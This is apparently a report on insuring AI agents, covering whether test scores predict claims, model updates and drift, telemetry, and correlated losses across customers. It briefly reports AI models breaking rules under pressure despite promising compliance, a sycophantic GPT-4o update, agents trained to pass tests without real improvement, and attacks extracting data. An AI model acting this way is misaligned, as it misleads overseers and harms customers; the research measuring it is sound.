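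An underwriter also has to consider how common each questionnaire answer is. Automated hardening, software that keeps enforcing secure settings on a company's machines, had the 5.58 ratio. But Marsh McLennan found that 96% of organisations already had it, so the ratio depends on the few that didn't. If 3% of all the organisations had an incident, the rate would be about 2.5% for those with hardening and 14% for those without. Nearly every applicant would answer yes, and that answer would hardly change the underwriter's estimate. Fixing serious flaws within seven days had a smaller ratio, 2.19, but only 24% of organisations aimed to do it. With the same overall rate, about 1.6% of those organisations and 3.5% of the rest would have an incident, a difference an underwriter could use for many more customers.

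Results were mixed for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. On two of the three questions about it, organisations with the protection had slightly more incidents than those without (a ratio below 1). Organisations that answered yes to all three questions had fewer. Larger companies may use the protection more often and also have more incidents, which is a more plausible explanation than the protection causing attacks. Marsh McLennan can't rule this out because it examined each control separately.

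By 2025 so many organisations had adopted multi-factor authentication that it no longer distinguished them well, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh found that organisations using a phishing-resistant version were still 9% less likely to suffer a breach, and those that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. For each additional 25% of laptops and workstations covered by attack-detection software, the risk was a further 10% lower. If those reductions compound, the risk would be about a third lower with every machine covered than with none. Hardening still ranked first, though Marsh's announcement doesn't include a new figure for it.

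AI certificates could lose their predictive value in the same way if nearly every insured agent had one.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Its authors have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer that produced one of the studies. The most consistent predictors of incidents were how much of an organisation's system attackers could reach and how quickly it installed security updates. The review concludes that how well a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. This is encouraging for AI testing, because a test measures what safeguards do, while a questionnaire mostly records that they exist.

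The same review warns against mistaking correlation for causation. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a company restore its files, so the companies that had it were probably better run in other ways. An AI test score might likewise predict claims because careful companies tend to do well on tests. An insurer could still use such a score for pricing, but a vendor that trained its agent to pass the test and changed nothing else might get a lower premium without having fewer accidents.

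### AIUC's index of incidents and usage

AIUC has tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per use, much as road-safety researchers count deaths per mile. According to Trout and colleagues, AIUC built two indexes, each starting at 1 in 2023.

The incident index is the average of four measures:

- incidents involving generative AI in the public AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures on content it removed or reported, and on notices from users
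- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reported content
- lawsuits involving generative AI, of which 173 fell within the three years

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that AI models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to give business use more weight.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19, which gives the 80% fall in incidents per unit of use. Incidents had grown by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. When AIUC removed each measure in turn, the ratio still fell by between 69% and 89%. When it removed two measures at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. It rose sharply in the other, which relied entirely on the two AI companies' figures, most of which were missing for 2023.

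Besides the short period and the reliance on consumer products, Trout and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The index mixes actual harm with attempts the companies stopped and unproven allegations. The incident database depends on press coverage, which may rise when AI is in the news and fall once failures become routine. OpenAI and Anthropic will report more violations if they get better at finding them. Businesses have reason to keep their failures quiet. They describe the result as "directional but not definitive".

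The improvement appears much smaller in one of the paper's own comparisons. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. The full index implies a fall of more than 50% a year. An advantage of this comparison is that both numbers come from the same company, but better detection of violations may have hidden part of the improvement.

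Even if the 80% figure is right, the index can't show that test scores predict losses. Benchmark scores rose during the same three years, but so did users' experience with AI and companies' spending on safeguards. The index also doesn't measure what incidents cost. It is more useful as an argument for basing premiums on usage. If a customer's use of AI grew 19-fold while its incidents per use fell by 80%, it would have nearly four times as many incidents. An insurer that based the premium on revenue might not have raised it at all.

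### A study that would settle the question

The simplest decisive study would test many agents, insure them and compare the claims of high and low scorers. The number of policies it needs depends on how different the two groups turn out to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of policies with a claim during the year. If 5% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers have a claim, the formula gives about 430 policies in each group. The whole comparison would rest on about 65 claims. Smaller differences and rarer claims require much larger groups.

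| High scorers with a claim | Low scorers with a claim | Policies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 7.5% | 10% | 2,000 |
| 1.5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

The incident rates in the two studies of security ratings were about 2% to 3%, so the third row may be the most realistic.

Insurers normally reject the worst applicants, but those taking part would have to cover some agents with poor scores to learn whether they have more claims. They would also need to give low and high scorers the same cover. If low scorers had a deductible of $100,000 and high scorers one of $10,000, the low scorers might make fewer claims even if they had more accidents, and would then wrongly appear safer.

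Claims staff should decide each claim without seeing the customer's score. The insurers should also record how much each customer uses its agent, what the agent can do and which industry it works in. They should then check whether adding the score improves a forecast based on those facts alone. Without that check, they could repeat the problem with company size in the cyber studies. Customers should also report losses below the deductible, since any difference would appear sooner in small losses, which are more common.

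Insurers could learn from a study like this whether they can use scores to set prices, but not whether helping a customer improve its score prevents losses. To find that out, they could offer free testing and repairs to a randomly chosen half of their customers and compare the two halves' claims. Random choice would make the halves similar in company size, industry and carefulness, so a large difference in claims would probably be due to the testing and repairs.

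Neither study would produce quick results. If insurers sold the policies throughout 2027, the last would run until the end of 2028, and lawsuits, which settle slowly, would delay the results further.

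## What happens to cover when the insured AI system changes

An AI insurance policy usually lasts a year, but the agent it covers may change every few weeks. After a material change, meaning one large enough that earlier test results may no longer describe the agent, the insurer may be covering an untested version at a price set for the previous one.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example at an airline | Who probably notices first |
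|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates or retires the model | A newer model starts answering passengers | The vendor |
| The customer alters prompts or tools | Staff let the agent change bookings | The airline |
| The data drift | A strike brings thousands of unfamiliar questions | Staff who handle complaints |
| New attacks appear | Somebody publishes a trick for extracting passengers' details | Attackers |

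The last two can make an agent riskier even if nobody has modified it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. The strike is an example of data drift. Concept drift would occur if the airline changed its fare rules and the agent kept quoting the old ones.

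Some underwriters ask about changes to the AI system before selling a policy. In PLUS's *Demystifying AI Episode 2 Transcript* (2024), the underwriter Alexandra Matthews describes checking how customers monitor performance and whether they can measure outside factors that the AI doesn't control. If they can't, the policy may exclude those factors.

### How much an update can change an agent

Replacing an agent's model with a better one can make the agent worse. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that two coding agents scored lower on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. One agent's success rate fell from 78.0% to 71.2%. The other's fell from 76.8% to 75.6%, which could easily be chance. *AgentSPEX* promotes a different way of building agents, which is a reason for caution about its evidence that existing ones are fragile.

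One likely reason for such falls is that developers tune an agent's instructions and software to the old model. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system of research agents, reports a more basic problem. After a switch to a model from another family, a formatting fault corrupted about 3% of tool names in the prompt, and the model then sent malformed requests to its tools. An agent that can't call the payment system properly may fail even if it understands the customer well.

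Average scores can also hide new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models. On one set of coding tasks, the old models solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and each new version failed between 17 and 40 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. An insurer that saw only the overall score would miss these failures if the new model solved enough other tasks to offset them.

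*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for insurers. The researchers gave three models the same role, memories and rules, then pressed them to break the rules in scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Gemma complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. The differences between Gemma and the other two were statistically significant, though the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

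A fall from 97.1% to 93.8% more than doubles the violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. If each violation were equally likely to cause a claim, the expected loss would more than double too. Asking the agent about its intentions would not have revealed the difference, because all three models promised in every run to follow the rules.

Newer versions of a model aren't always safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4.

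### Changes that nobody announces

A customer can't report an update it doesn't know about. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes hourly checks of 189 connections to hosted models, from 10 providers, over more than four months. Each check sent the model the single letter "x" and tested whether the probabilities for its next word or symbol had shifted. The checks found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per connection per year. At that rate, an agent using one connection would have about a 58% chance of at least one change during a one-year policy.

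The rate ranged from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none across OpenAI's 19 connections. The method can't distinguish a new model from a change in the provider's hardware or software, and some changes may have made no practical difference. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

Other tests suggest that unannounced changes can affect behaviour that matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. In a much smaller manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and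 one that failed a security check the next. The second result is weak evidence because a model can write different code each time even if it hasn't changed.

### What a policy can say about changes

Sellers of AI insurance don't appear to publish clauses on what happens when the model changes. Some, such as Armilla, name drift as a cause of loss. CFC (2026), a specialist insurance firm in London, announced in June that it would address model drift across several existing products. By contrast, PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) describes general liability policies' protection against drift as fragmented. Naming drift helps a customer whose agent slowly gets worse, but it doesn't settle whether the customer has to report a model update.

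An insurer could require the customer to report material changes. Law360 advises companies to spell out any duty to update the insurer on their use of AI during the policy. The duty should cover only changes that the customer knows about or could reasonably discover, and the policy should state the penalty for failing to report one. According to Haynes Boone's *5 issues for policyholders pursuing recovery litigation to consider*, some US state laws and policies limit an insurer's right to avoid cover because of a wrong statement in an application, for example by requiring the statement to be material to the risk behind the claim. A customer would want similar protection if it forgot to report a harmless update.

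**Tying cover to a named version** would be simpler. Mosaic's cover with Munich Re may come close to this. Mosaic's Dennis Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the company sets each performance threshold "based on the specific AI model" and the vendor's guarantee. A replacement model would presumably need a new assessment. But a customer could lose its cover on the day the vendor retires the old model.

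Even a fixed version may not behave consistently. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one of a model's measured biases halved between June and August, and that the model began refusing two questions it had previously answered. The researchers had used the most specific model name the provider offered. They concluded that fixing a model's weights does not fix its behavior, because the provider can also change the software that runs it.

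A third option is to require a **retest within a set time** after an update, such as 30 days. The policy has to specify who bears losses in the meantime. It might keep the full $1 million limit for old tasks but cap cover for new ones at $100,000 until the agent passes.

**Automatic cover within stated bounds** would avoid many of these retests. For example, an insurer could accept any model as long as the airline's payment system still caps refunds at $100,000 a day. The cap doesn't protect against bad advice, so the insurer might still want to see a test of the agent's answers.

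The insurer could also change the price during the year. If an update raises a $60,000 yearly premium to $90,000 with six months left, the customer would owe another $15,000. Customers may hide changes if reporting them can only raise the price, so the policy should give refunds for changes that reduce the risk.

The insurer's last resort is **non-renewal**, which leaves it covering the changed agent until the year ends. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audits, with time between them to fix problems. Customers that fix the problems would keep their terms, and the others would face a different premium or lose cover at renewal.

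### AIUC's list of material changes

In its July 2026 answer to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC asked the board to define a material change. It proposed a change that could reasonably alter the importance or risk of an AI system, the effectiveness of a safeguard, the limits within which the organisation approved the system, or an earlier audit's conclusion. It gave ten groups of examples:

- the model, its version, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings
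- prompts, policies, guardrails or the sources the system searches
- data sources, rights or sensitivity, or the data the system meets in use
- tools, connected systems or the ability to run code or contact outsiders
- permissions, spending authority or approval thresholds
- memory, autonomy or interaction with other agents
- monitoring, logs, recovery or human oversight
- hosting, suppliers or other critical third parties
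- scale, location, customers or intended use
- new threats, incidents, worsening performance or newly discovered capabilities

The list covers all four kinds of change, but it is too broad to use as a reporting duty by itself. An airline that edits its agent's prompt every day would have to decide each time whether the edit could alter the risk. Insurers could make this easier by setting thresholds, such as requiring a report when the agent gets a new tool that can move money.

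AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one. The organisation would identify which risks, safeguards, tests and approvals a change affects and recheck only those, provided it can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If the change takes the system outside its approved limits, the organisation should revisit its decision to use the system before expanding that use.

That condition is easier to meet for a new tool than for a new model. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, adding a written role and memories of resisting pressure raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but had no significant effect on the other two models. A safeguard that consists of instructions may therefore stop working when the model changes. A refund limit that the payment system enforces should still work, so testers don't need to retest it.

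AIUC's own standard largely lets the company decide which changes to its AI system need formal approval. The company must document that decision and run internal tests before making those changes. Outside tests happen only quarterly, so a company could use a new model for almost three months before an outsider tests it.

### A new refund power and a new model in the same month

Suppose an online retailer buys a one-year policy in January for an AI support agent that only answers questions. The policy covers customers' claims and any money the agent wrongly pays out. In June, the retailer wants to let the agent issue refunds of up to $200, and the vendor announces it will replace the model the same month.

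*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, describes changing the model and the prompt at the same time as the riskiest case. It recommends testing each change separately before testing them together, so the retailer should test the new model without refunds, then the old model with refunds, and finally the new model with refunds.

| Test | Why repeat or add it | Who should pay |
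|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer questions | Either change could affect the answers | The vendor for its model, the retailer for its own set-up |
| Genuine refund requests | The agent has a new power | The retailer |
| Attempts to get unauthorised refunds | The agent has a new power, and the new model may resist less | The retailer |
| Requests to the payment system | The new model may format them wrongly | The retailer, with the vendor fixing faults in its model |
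| General attacks and false answers | The model is new | The vendor, with a smaller test by the retailer |
| The $200 limit | The payment system is newly connected | The retailer, once |

The retailer doesn't need to repeat the audit of its data-retention policy or its staff training, unless the new model also changes how it handles data.

For the first test, the retailer reruns 2,000 old questions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the drift between two versions as

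drift = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

Suppose the old and new versions of a system receive the same 2,000 customer questions, and the outcome (answering, refusing or passing the customer to staff) differs for 60 of them, or 3%. Staff should read those 60 conversations, since some of the changes may be improvements. They should also check a sample of the other 1,940, because comparing outcomes doesn't detect cases where both versions answer but only one answers correctly.

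The retailer should also run the old version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2023 comparison of GPT models in which two runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. A 3% difference between the old and new models could therefore be ordinary variation.

Adding refunds could also damage the agent's old behaviour. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) proposes keeping the old tests hidden while the developer adapts the prompt and then counting how many the agent still passes. If the tests were visible, the developer might fix only the answers they check.

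Suppose the agent wrongly approves 10 of 2,000 test refunds with the old model and 22 with the new one. With 50,000 refund requests a year and an average loss of $80, the expected annual loss is $20,000 with the old model and $44,000 with the new one. Because the retailer tested the two models separately, it knows the new model accounts for the increase. If the vendor still offers the old model, the retailer can keep using it for refunds until either company fixes the problem.

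The insurer can reasonably treat the two changes differently. The policy can exclude refunds until the agent passes its tests, because the retailer decides when refunds start. The vendor decides when to replace the model, so cover for existing tasks should continue for a short period while the retailer tests the new one. If refunds start on 1 July with the old model, they add $10,000 of expected losses to the rest of the policy year, so an insurer aiming for a 60% loss ratio would charge about $17,000 more.

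The table divides the testing costs sensibly, but the retailer may end up paying nearly all of them unless its contract requires the vendor to contribute. If an outside test costs $15,000 and the vendor replaces the model four times a year, full retests would cost $60,000 a year, which could be as much as the premium. It would be cheaper to run automated internal tests after every update and use outside tests only when the system gains new powers or does badly on an internal test.

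### Does continuous monitoring reduce claims?

Cyber insurers used to rely on yearly questionnaires, but many now scan customers' systems throughout the policy and warn them about weaknesses. Trout and colleagues argue that this improves insurers' results, citing regulators' figures for the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. They report that the quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market, and 29% better on average. The gap between the best and worst quarters of groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged.

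These figures don't show how much of the difference came from monitoring. An insurer that scans applicants and rejects the riskiest would have fewer claims even if it never scanned the others again. It could also have a lower loss ratio just by charging more. Trout and colleagues believe that accurate pricing alone can't explain the gap. They credit both the choice of customers and the help insurers give them, but the figures don't separate these two effects.

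Luck must also account for some of the gap, because the comparison sorts insurers by their results. Suppose all 20 insurers were equally good, with an expected loss ratio of 60%, and chance moved each one's yearly result by about 15 points (one standard deviation). The best five would still have loss ratios about 36 points lower than the worst five. If a few very large ransomware claims doubled the effect of chance, the gap would be about 73 points. The comparison would be more convincing if the same insurers had the lowest loss ratios every year and monitored their customers more than the others did.

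Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, in which losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. This comparison doesn't depend on premiums, but companies that buy cyber insurance may already have been better at adapting to new attacks. They acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security, partly because insurance can encourage crimes such as ransomware. A randomised trial of monitoring, like the one suggested earlier for AI testing and repairs, would be a fairer test.

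For AI agents, some monitoring is cheap enough to use without strong evidence that it reduces claims. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly check would cost 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. The check can't show whether a change is dangerous, but a customer could use it to decide when to rerun its tests. It works only with models that reveal the probabilities behind their answers. Of the connections the researchers could reach on a large marketplace, 23% provided these probabilities.

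### Telemetry from model and cloud providers

Model and cloud providers could help insurers notice changes as well as measure usage. Trout and colleagues also want them to share which model version each customer uses, how the customer structures its prompts, which tools its agent calls and in what order, and whether the agent stops for human approval when it should. An insurer with this information could learn within a day that the retailer's agent had begun issuing refunds. It could also warn customers about a faulty update, which might affect many of them at once.

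Privacy is one objection, because an agent's logs can contain customers' names, complaints and bank details. AIUC warns that storing a model's written reasoning adds risks to privacy, security and legal confidentiality, and that the reasoning may not show how the model reached its decision. It recommends instead recording what the agent did, including its tool calls, permissions and human approvals. Those records can be sensitive too, but an insurer often needs only totals and averages. To price cover for refunds, it could use their number and average size without knowing who received them.

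Customers may also worry about trade secrets. A vendor's prompts and sequences of tool calls can reveal how its product works, and its insurer may also cover its competitors. Model providers have similar concerns about outsiders examining their models' internals after an incident. Limiting telemetry to totals and version numbers would help protect trade secrets during routine monitoring, but investigating a large claim might require much more data.

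The insurer would also depend on companies whose interests differ from its own. If a model update causes a loss, the company with the best evidence may be the provider from which the insurer wants to recover its money. A provider can also change what it shares. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had stopped accepting their very short requests for GPT-4.1 through the marketplace they used, though OpenAI's own service still accepted them. An insurer that used a provider's data to set prices would need another way to monitor its customers if the data stopped, such as testing their agents itself.

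## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

An insurer could test 1,000 customers' AI agents, find nothing wrong with any of them and still receive 300 large claims in the same week. If the agents run on the same foundation model, a faulty update to that model can make many of them fail together. This is an example of accumulation risk. Testing a single agent measures how often it fails, but not whether other customers' agents will fail at the same time.

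### What insured agents have in common

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have more than 80% of the business market for foundation models, according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then reversed the change a week later because many users found the updated model sycophantic. If a similar update reached customer-service agents, they might all become more willing to grant undeserved refunds.

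Agents built on different models can also share a weakness. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have exposed customer data through every agent built on it. Some attacks work against nearly all models, and a court ruling can affect many customers at once. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports on research in which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that AI losses can spread even when clients use different providers.

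There are some reasons for optimism. Trout and colleagues note that each provider offers several models with different weaknesses, that most companies building agents keep a backup from another provider, and that developers fix flaws quickly. Backups probably help more with outages than with wrong answers, because a company must notice the wrong answers before it switches. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many agents, but none has caused a major loss.

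Insurers could test for shared weaknesses by giving two customers' agents the same 2,000 questions. If each agent fails 20 and their failures are unrelated, the agents should have almost no failures in common (0.2 on average). If they have ten in common, insuring both customers is riskier than insurers would expect from the agents' separate scores. But this test wouldn't reveal a fault introduced by a later update. Insurers also need to know which models, cloud services and tools their customers depend on. Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically.

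### Why more policies do not help

Suppose a carrier sells 1,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit and a $300,000 annual premium, and so collects $300 million a year. One faulty update then causes losses that reach the full limit on 300 of the policies. The carrier owes $3 billion, or ten years' premiums. If it had sold 2,000 policies to similar customers, it would have collected $600 million a year and owed $6 billion, which is still ten years' premiums.

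If such an update has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $30 million a year, or $30,000 per policy. The expected loss would be the same if each customer had an independent 0.3% chance each year of a $10 million loss. The table shows how far the yearly cost per policy would typically differ from that average (one standard deviation).

| Policies sold | Independent losses | One shared cause |
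|---|---|---|
| 100 | $55,000 | $298,000 |
| 1,000 | $17,000 | $298,000 |
| 10,000 | $5,500 | $298,000 |

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives the general formula. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure, S is the average loss per policy when one happens, and I is the average loss when it doesn't. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula, so selling more of them can't remove this variance. In the example, q is 1%, S is $3 million and I is zero (leaving ordinary claims aside), which gives a standard deviation of $298,000.

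The carrier must also have the money to pay in the bad year. Regulators typically expect insurers to hold enough capital for a loss that happens once in 200 years, so they would expect this carrier to be prepared for one that happens once in 100 years. It would need $2.7 billion beyond the year's premiums. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $216 million a year, or $216,000 per policy, which is about seven times the expected loss.

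### Low limits and reinsurance

Carriers can reduce the problem by selling smaller policies. With limits of $1 million, the same update would cost the carrier at most $300 million. But a customer that needs $10 million of cover would then have to buy from ten carriers, and the update would still cost insurers $3 billion in total.

Reinsurance spreads the loss more widely. The carrier might bear the first $500 million from any one event and pay reinsurers to cover the next $2.5 billion. The contract then has to define what counts as one event, because if a court decided that the 300 claims were separate events of $10 million each, none would reach $500 million and the reinsurers would pay nothing. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify what makes losses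 count as one, such as similar false answers caused by the same bad dataset.

Reinsurers face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they cover many carriers whose customers use the same models. If a reinsurer took on all $2.5 billion from each of five such carriers, one update could cost it $12.5 billion. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re thinks flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries, and that these losses are hard to model with existing methods. Reinsurance News reports a similar concern at Swiss Re Institute, and Visavadia (2026) reports one at the broker Aon in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*.

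Insurers do not seem to offer cover for this risk. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 26 insurance products, endorsements and types of exclusion. They found no product that covers losses accumulating across many insurers' customers.

### Excluding failures of the foundation model

Trout and colleagues recommend that carriers exclude foundation model failures. In the example, this exclusion would save the carrier $3 billion, but the 300 customers would bear the loss. They could probably recover little from the model's developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. Under such a cap, a customer that paid $200,000 and lost $10 million would recover at most 2% of its loss. Developers offer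 broader protection against intellectual property claims.

The exclusion is also hard to apply. Say an airline has told its agent to do whatever it takes to keep passengers happy. After a model update, the agent starts promising refunds that the airline doesn't offer. The insurer blames the model, because the policy excludes model failures. To get paid, the airline has to blame its own instruction, which could weaken its case if it later sues the developer.

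An investigator could put the same 1,000 questions to the old and new models, with and without the airline's instruction, and count the false promises:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 3 |
| New model | 2 | 60 |

Both sides would be partly right given these results, because the instruction did little harm before the update and the new model rarely makes false promises without the instruction. The policy should therefore state what the insurer pays when the model and the customer's configuration both contribute to a loss.

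To run this experiment, the investigator needs logs of the model version, the agent's instructions, the documents it consulted and its tool calls. Trout and colleagues would also check any data the customer used to adjust the model. Some evidence may be gone by then, because the developer has retired the old model or somebody has changed a web page that misled the agent. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify such an investigation, but 300 claims after one update would together justify one. The investigator would still have to check each customer's configuration.

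### How much cover the model developers have

The developers have little insurance compared with the claims they face. In October 2025, Insurance Journal cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One source said the real figure was significantly lower, and all the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of potential losses. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times as large as OpenAI's reported maximum. CSIS says Anthropic is paying it from its own funds.

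Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can hold money for future claims and buy reinsurance, but the owner still bears any loss that reinsurers don't cover. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which helped OpenAI find insurance, said the insurance industry lacked enough capacity to cover model developers. According to CSIS, he told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

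Insurers also have trouble judging the developers' models. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis in which Gallagher Re blamed this on restricted access to the most capable models and on public benchmarks where most models now score near the maximum. Gallagher Re concluded that insurers "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Dangerous-capability evaluations and safety audits could help insurers assess this risk. The evaluations test whether a model can do things such as help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer networks by itself. They indicate how severe a disaster could be, but not how likely one is. Safety audits examine the developer, including how well it protects its models from theft and whether it follows its own rules for releasing them. Audits are more informative about likelihood, but too few disasters have occurred for anyone to convert an audit result into a probability.

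### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures nuclear power companies. If five developers shared the cost of a $10 billion disaster equally, each would pay $2 billion even if only one was at fault, so they would have a strong reason to check each other's safety.

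A mutual could require its members to undergo evaluations and audits and charge more to those that did badly, much as nuclear insurers adjust premiums after engineering inspections. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very little data, probably thanks to on-site inspections and their own engineers. This is encouraging for AI, which also lacks data. But AI developers are direct rivals and may not want to reveal their models' weaknesses to each other, so the inspectors would have to work for the mutual and keep the details from its members.

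Five members are also very few for a mutual insurer. An attack that worked against all their models could cause losses for every member at once, leaving no unaffected member to help pay. Trout and colleagues expect the mutual to work with conventional insurers and reinsurers, but not to get most of its capacity from them.

### Catastrophe bonds

With a catastrophe bond, investors put up money in advance. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer uses some or all of it to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back, with high interest for taking the risk.

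A catastrophe bond needs a clear trigger, which is difficult to define for AI. A bond might pay if a developer's service stops for 48 hours, but such an outage may cost customers little, while a model that stays online and gives wrong answers could cost them billions. Leung and colleagues say these bonds don't exist for AI yet because there is no accepted trigger. Even in cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

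Investors would want evaluations and audits before buying the bond because the developer knows far more about its models than they do. Those results would soon become outdated, since the developer might replace its main model many times during a three-year bond. The contract could require a new evaluation before each major release and raise the interest rate if the model exceeds a set level of dangerous capability. A bad score shouldn't trigger a payout, because that would take investors' money when nobody had suffered a loss.

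### Government backstops

Governments may have to pay for the largest disasters. The United States has shared the cost of nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Conventional insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model.

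CSIS supports a government backstop but warns against copying the nuclear one. The United States has about 100 commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, so it is easy to tell when an accident has happened. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries, and officials would have to decide which losses counted. CSIS wants the government to pay only for catastrophes it has certified, and only for losses above an amount that the industry bears.

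A government can ask for something in return, such as better security, more transparency or a share of the premiums. Safety audits could check that developers keep to these terms. Trout and colleagues also suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models' ability to help with cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction. No private tester could produce such scores. Insurers would have to take them largely on trust, and a developer might find it hard to challenge a bad one.

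The main danger of a government backstop is moral hazard, because developers have less reason to prevent the worst losses if taxpayers cover them for free. Trout and colleagues cite evidence of moral hazard under the US terrorism backstop, which they call a straight subsidy, while the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit. Leung and colleagues expect an AI backstop to come last, after mutuals and bonds, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

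### The part of the premium that testing does not reduce

In the example of 1,000 policies, the shared risk accounts for $246,000 of each $300,000 premium, with $30,000 for expected losses and $216,000 for capital. The other $54,000 covers ordinary claims and expenses, so a customer that halves its agent's failure rate would save less than $27,000, or 9% of the premium. The shared part would be smaller at a carrier with low limits or a workable exclusion, but it wouldn't fall when one customer made its agent safer.

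The pricing formula that Trout and colleagues propose hides this because it multiplies the expected loss by a factor for accumulation. For the bank in the earlier example, a factor of 1.2 added $40,000 before the profit margin. When the bank halved its agent's failure rate, the formula also halved this charge, even though a faulty update was as likely as before. If the insurer had instead added a fixed $40,000, the premium would have fallen from $300,000 to $175,000 rather than to $150,000.

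Customers who share a model can limit the damage from a faulty update by capping refunds in their payment systems and, if the developer allows it, by waiting a week before installing the update. Insurers could reasonably give discounts for these precautions, but a better score on a test of the current model doesn't justify the same discount.

The developer can reduce the loss much more by releasing updates in stages. If it gave the update to 5% of its customers first and found the fault there, the carrier would pay about 15 policy limits instead of 300, or $150 million instead of $3 billion. But the developer doesn't pay its customers' premiums, so discounting those premiums gives it little reason to release updates more carefully.

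## Are premium discounts large enough to pay for safety work?

A company that makes its AI agent safer has to pay for engineers, tests and audits. It gets some of that money back if its insurer lowers the premium, but it can also gain in other ways. The work pays for itself if

cost of the work < premium saved + uninsured losses avoided + profit on sales won

Uninsured losses include the deductible, anything above the limit or outside the policy, and staff time spent on mistakes that never become claims. The effect of testing on sales matters mostly to companies that sell agents, because a large customer may refuse to buy an untested one.

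### What a 25% discount would buy

The bank in the earlier example pays $300,000 a year to insure its customer-service agent. A 25% discount would save it $75,000.

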